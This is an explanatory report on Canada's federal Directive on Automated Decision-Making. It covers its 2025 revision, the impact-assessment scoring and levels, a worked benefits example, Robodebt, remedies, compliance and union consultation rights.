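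National security systems are also exempt, although the Government of Canada tells departments to meet as many of the requirements as they safely can. Systems from before April 2020 are exempt until a department changes them significantly, for example by using them on a new group of people. The immigration department did this when it extended its 2018 sorting models to more countries. The rules cover the kind of name matching that the border agency's software does, but that software could still be exempt because of its age or security role.

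Federal employees have the same protection as the public. If a department used software to score staff when deciding whom to lay off, it would presumably have to follow the directive.

### The 2025 revision

The Treasury Board Secretariat revised the directive in 2025 after its fourth review. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) compares the draft revision with the previous version. The final wording may differ from the draft in places.

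Departments previously had to test systems for bias before launch. The draft added tests for accuracy and for effects on human rights. Departments would also keep a record of complaints, unexpected effects and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use it to fix problems. Overrides are a useful warning sign because a jump from 2 per cent of cases one month to 15 per cent the next probably means that the software or the applications have changed.

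A senior official would have to approve each risk assessment and send the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat a summary of how the system meets the rules. The Secretariat would publish a yearly summary for the whole government. Even the lowest-risk systems would need a public notice, which the 2023 version of the Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* did not require.

Under the draft, departments would also no longer have to publish the source code of software they own. Few members of the public would read the code, but researchers might have found errors in it. The draft removed the section on consequences for breaking the rules as well. This matters less than it seems, because the Treasury Board has general powers over departments that ignore its policies. It is still an odd change in a revision meant to strengthen oversight.

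### How the Algorithmic Impact Assessment works

A department grades a system's risk with a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The department completes it at the start of the design phase and again before launch, and must publish the final result in both official languages. The May 2026 version has 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points and 41 safeguard questions worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. Questions about data and about the effects on people account for almost two-thirds of the risk points.

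The department adds up its risk points. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the points for safeguards, it deducts 15 per cent from the risk score. The result is expressed as a percentage of 169, which determines the level. Up to 25 per cent is Level I, 26 to 50 is Level II, 51 to 75 is Level III and anything higher is Level IV.

The deduction can move a system to a lower level. A system with 95 risk points scores 56 per cent, which is Level III. With the deduction it scores 48 per cent, which is Level II, and a human no longer has to make the final decision. A department gets the full deduction if it has at least 62 safeguard points, and none below that.

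A worse flaw in the instructions is that departments are supposed to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. A team that has never checked how its system affects people with disabilities could therefore get a lower risk score than a team that checked and found a problem. A question should get the highest score until someone can answer it.

The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* explains that the number of points for each question reflects how important the Secretariat considers it relative to the others. The percentages therefore rest on judgments that people could reasonably dispute, even though the figures look precise.

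The level determines the main duties, which the table summarises from the 2024 draft.

| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Plain-language notice in every service channel | Same | Notice must also point to a published explanation | Same as III |
| Explanation | General explanation, published | Also a personal explanation with each refusal | Same as II | Same as II |
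| Final decision | System may decide alone | System may decide alone | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Study of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Approval | Assistant deputy minister | Assistant deputy minister | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

Testing for bias, monitoring results, consulting lawyers and telling people how to challenge a decision are compulsory at every level.

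### A worked example: "approve now" or "send to an officer"

Suppose a department wants a system to read applications for an income benefit. The system would approve clear cases immediately and send all the others to an officer, sorted by complexity. It couldn't refuse anyone. The directive covers both tasks, because approving a claim is a decision and sorting the others helps an officer make one.

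The scores below are illustrative guesses for such a system.

| Area | Maximum points | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 9 |
| System | 17 | 7 |
| Algorithm | 15 | 6 |
| Type of decision | 8 | 4 |
| Impact on people | 52 | 16 |
| Data | 55 | 24 |
| Total | 169 | 66 |

The data score is fairly high because the system reads people's incomes and work histories. The impact score is moderate because the department can correct a wrong approval, and an applicant sent to an officer loses time but not the benefit. A total of 66 points is 39 per cent, or Level II. The deduction for good safeguards would lower the score to 33 per cent, still Level II.

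Two assessments suggest that this estimate is reasonable. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* lists Level I requirements for a tool that finds Employment Insurance claims that a recalculation would not change. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* puts a prototype assistant to help clear the pay backlog at Level II.

At Level II the department would have to do the following under the draft rules:

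- Consult its lawyers while the project is still a concept, and complete the first assessment at the start of the design phase.
- Test the data and the model for accuracy and bias, and study how the system could affect different groups.
- Get at least one qualified expert to review the system, and publish the review or a plain-language summary.
- Train the staff who use or manage the system.
- Publish the final assessment and get the responsible assistant deputy minister's approval before launch.
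- Tell applicants, wherever they apply, that software will make or assist the decision, and publish an explanation of how it works.
- Give anyone an officer later refuses a personal explanation, including how the officer used the system's output.
- Keep checking results after launch, let staff override the system, and publish how well it is working.

The bias test should compare how often different groups get a fast answer. Suppose the system immediately approves 60 per cent of eligible applicants in cities but only 35 per cent of those in rural areas. The department would miss this gap if it tested only whether the approvals were correct.

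### If the system may refuse a claim

The directive forbids software from refusing a benefit by itself, but only at Levels III and IV. At Level II, a system may refuse a claim without an official looking at it, as long as the applicant gets a personal explanation and a way to challenge the result, and staff check the system's quality.

Adding refusals would raise the score, because a wrong refusal can leave someone unable to pay the rent. In the example above, the system would need about 20 more points to reach Level III. If the department had earned the deduction, the system would need about 35 more, which is nearly all the points left in the impact section. So a department that earns the deduction through good paperwork might be able to let software refuse claims on its own. The law behind a particular benefit may still require an official to decide, which is one reason to consult lawyers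 early.

If the system reached Level III, a human would have to make every final decision, so the software could recommend refusals but not issue them. The head of the department would also have to approve the system, and employees would need recurring training that covers how it works technically. The department would lose most of the time saved on refusals, but it could keep the time saved on approvals if it handled them in a separate system with a lower score.

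A simpler and better rule would require an official to look at the case before any system refuses a benefit, whatever the score. The immigration department already works this way with its sorting models. Most of the time saved comes from approving easy cases, and a mistaken approval doesn't harm the applicant.

Australia's Robodebt scheme is the best-known example of what can happen otherwise. From 2015, the Australian government compared welfare recipients' yearly incomes in tax records with the incomes they had reported every two weeks. Its software often spread the yearly figure evenly across the year. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then lost the job and claimed benefits, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in each of the 26 fortnights, including those on benefits. The government then demanded money back, and the person had to prove there was no debt.

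The Australian government wrongly pursued hundreds of thousands of people before it abandoned the method in 2019. A Royal Commission later called the scheme "crude and cruel". Officials had received legal advice in 2014 that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, so a duty to consult lawyers would not have been enough. Requiring an official to check actual pay records before issuing a demand would have stopped the scheme. Canada's directive requires a human decision only at Level III and above, and an official could satisfy that rule by just clicking "confirm" on the software's figure, which would not protect anyone.

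### Chat assistants that decide nothing

A general assistant such as CANChat is mostly outside the directive, because drafting an email or brainstorming does not affect anyone's rights. But the directive does apply when an officer pastes in a benefit file and asks for a summary to help decide whether the person qualifies, even though nobody has assessed the assistant for that purpose. Departments therefore need rules about what employees may do with an assistant, as well as which assistants they may use.

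The Treasury Board Secretariat's guide on generative AI, first published in 2023, fills part of this gap. It sets out six principles for employees, known as FASTER: fair, accountable, secure, transparent, educated and relevant. Employees should check the output, be open about using AI, understand the tool's limits and consider whether the task needs AI. The guide also warns against putting personal or sensitive information into public tools.

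Security rules are stricter about what information a tool may process. The government labels much of its personal information Protected B, which means its release could cause serious harm. Das and colleagues found that many of the internal tools in the government's AI register are certified for Protected B information. An employee may use such a tool to process a client's medical letter if the job requires it, but may not use a free web chatbot. The Privacy Act applies in either case, so the department needs a lawful reason to use the information and must protect it.

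The Official Languages Act sets out when departments must serve the public in both English and French. It also requires computer systems that employees use widely to work in both languages in regions designated as bilingual, which include Ottawa-Gatineau. An AI assistant that writes well in English but clumsily in French could put French-speaking employees at a disadvantage even if every menu is translated, so a department should test the quality of its answers in both languages before buying it.

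### What a person can do about a bad decision

Someone who loses a benefit usually challenges the decision within the government first. An Employment Insurance claimant has 30 days to ask for a reconsideration, in which another official reviews the case, and can then appeal to the Social Security Tribunal. Reconsideration is free, and it can fix a simple error quickly if the official examines the evidence rather than just rerunning the software.

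Visa applicants generally have no such appeal and must ask the Federal Court for permission to challenge a refusal. The court considers whether the decision was reasonable and the process fair. If not, it normally sends the case to a different officer for a new decision.

In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), an Iranian applicant challenged the immigration department's refusal to give him a work permit to run a business in Canada. He argued that the decision depended on AI because the department had used Chinook, its tool for bulk processing. The judge accepted that AI had assembled some of the input, which is more than the department has said about Chinook. But he found that an officer had made the decision, and that the court had to assess whether it was reasonable, regardless of any use of AI. He upheld the refusal.

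This test is sensible for a refusal with clear reasons. It is much less helpful to someone whose application was put in a slower queue by a biased sorting model, since the reasons for the final decision will not mention the sorting. The court can order a department to make an overdue decision, but an applicant would have to go to court for that order and might never learn why the delay occurred. The directive is an internal government policy, so breaking it does not by itself normally entitle anyone to a remedy.

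A person can also complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who investigates free of charge. The Privacy Act requires departments to take reasonable steps to ensure that information they use in a decision about someone is accurate. In 2023, Commissioner Philippe Dufresne found that the border agency had not met this requirement with its ArriveCAN app, which wrongly told about 10,000 travellers to quarantine in 2022. The Commissioner can only make recommendations to a department, and cannot fine it or order it to change a system.

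### Privacy reform in late 2026

The Privacy Act came into force in 1983. Successive privacy commissioners have asked for the power to issue binding orders and for a law requiring departments to assess privacy risks before they launch a program. Treasury Board policy already requires these assessments, but the Treasury Board can change its policy without a vote in Parliament.

The government's last major privacy bill, C-27, died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. It mainly covered private companies and would also have created a law on AI in the private sector. When the government tabled its 2026 budget, it was still planning the laws that the planned Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission would enforce. New rules for companies could affect the firms that sell AI to departments, but Parliament would have to change the Privacy Act to give people stronger rights against the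 departments themselves. It would be better to do that before departments automate many more decisions.

### Do departments follow the rules?

There is too little public information to calculate a compliance rate. In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University published a database of about 300 federal uses of AI and automation, when the government had published roughly 18 impact assessments. But many of the 300 did not need an assessment, because they were experiments, older systems or tools that made no decisions.

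The AI register has not solved the problem, because it does not show how many of its systems need an assessment. In *Canada's proposed AI Register*, the law professor Teresa Scassa suggested linking each entry to its assessment. She noted that assessments are supposed to be on the government's open data portal, but only some are. If each entry had that link and a yes-or-no field for whether the directive applies, anyone could quickly count the missing assessments.

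Some departments do take the process seriously. The Government of Canada's *Open Government Portal* includes assessments of tools for veterans' disability benefits, privately sponsored refugees and remote reporting to the border agency. In March 2026, Public Services and Procurement Canada published one for a search assistant that helps pay advisers find the right policy (*GC HR and Pay*, 2026). The assistant summarises rules and leaves decisions about the case to the adviser, so the department could have argued that the tool needed no assessment.

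Part of the problem may be that the rules are hard to apply. Ashley Casovan, who worked on the directive, told MPs that departments had looked for the standard they would need to meet, but "that wasn't developed", according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. The Open Government Partnership, an international organisation that promotes transparency, says the Treasury Board has been making the questionnaire easier to use and more flexible for low-impact systems "in order to encourage compliance".

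Das and colleagues found that entries in the register rarely explain how departments train staff to interpret a system's output or recognise its failures. The study covered only what departments disclosed, so it does not prove that the training is missing. Training matters because human review is the directive's main protection at the higher levels, and its value depends on whether reviewers know when to distrust the software.

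Auditors have done little to check whether departments follow the AI rules. None of the nine reports the Auditor General released on 29 October 2026 appears to be an audit of compliance with them, judging by The Canadian Press' *The auditor general just released nine reports* (2026). Oversight therefore falls mainly to the Treasury Board Secretariat, which also wrote the strategy urging departments to adopt AI. The public would learn more from an audit of 20 randomly chosen systems in regular use than from another version of the register.

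### What say employees have

Many federal collective agreements have a clause on technological change. Except in an emergency, the employer must typically give the union at least 180 days' written notice before introducing technology that will significantly change employees' jobs or working conditions. The notice must describe the change and give the approximate number and location of the employees affected. The employer must then consult the union and make reasonable efforts to provide training, during paid hours, to employees who need new skills. For a system due to start on 1 April 2027, the union should receive notice by 3 October 2026.

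A union can file a grievance if the employer skips these steps, but it cannot veto the technology. The clauses also suit a new machine or pay system better than AI. An AI assistant may arrive in an office software update and take over a little more work every few months, with no single change large enough to require notice. Managers who don't replace retirees because a tool can do part of the work may also argue that no current employee's job has changed.

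The agreements covering PSAC's largest groups in the core public administration expired in the summer of 2025, which opened these clauses to renegotiation. Union demands on AI mostly concern protecting jobs, retraining workers and keeping human staff on phone lines. To make such demands enforceable, the unions would need wording that covers software updates and unfilled vacancies, and a right to see the impact assessment before a system launches. Sharing the assessment early would take the government almost no extra work, since it has to publish it anyway, and the employees who handle the files are likely to spot mistakes in it.
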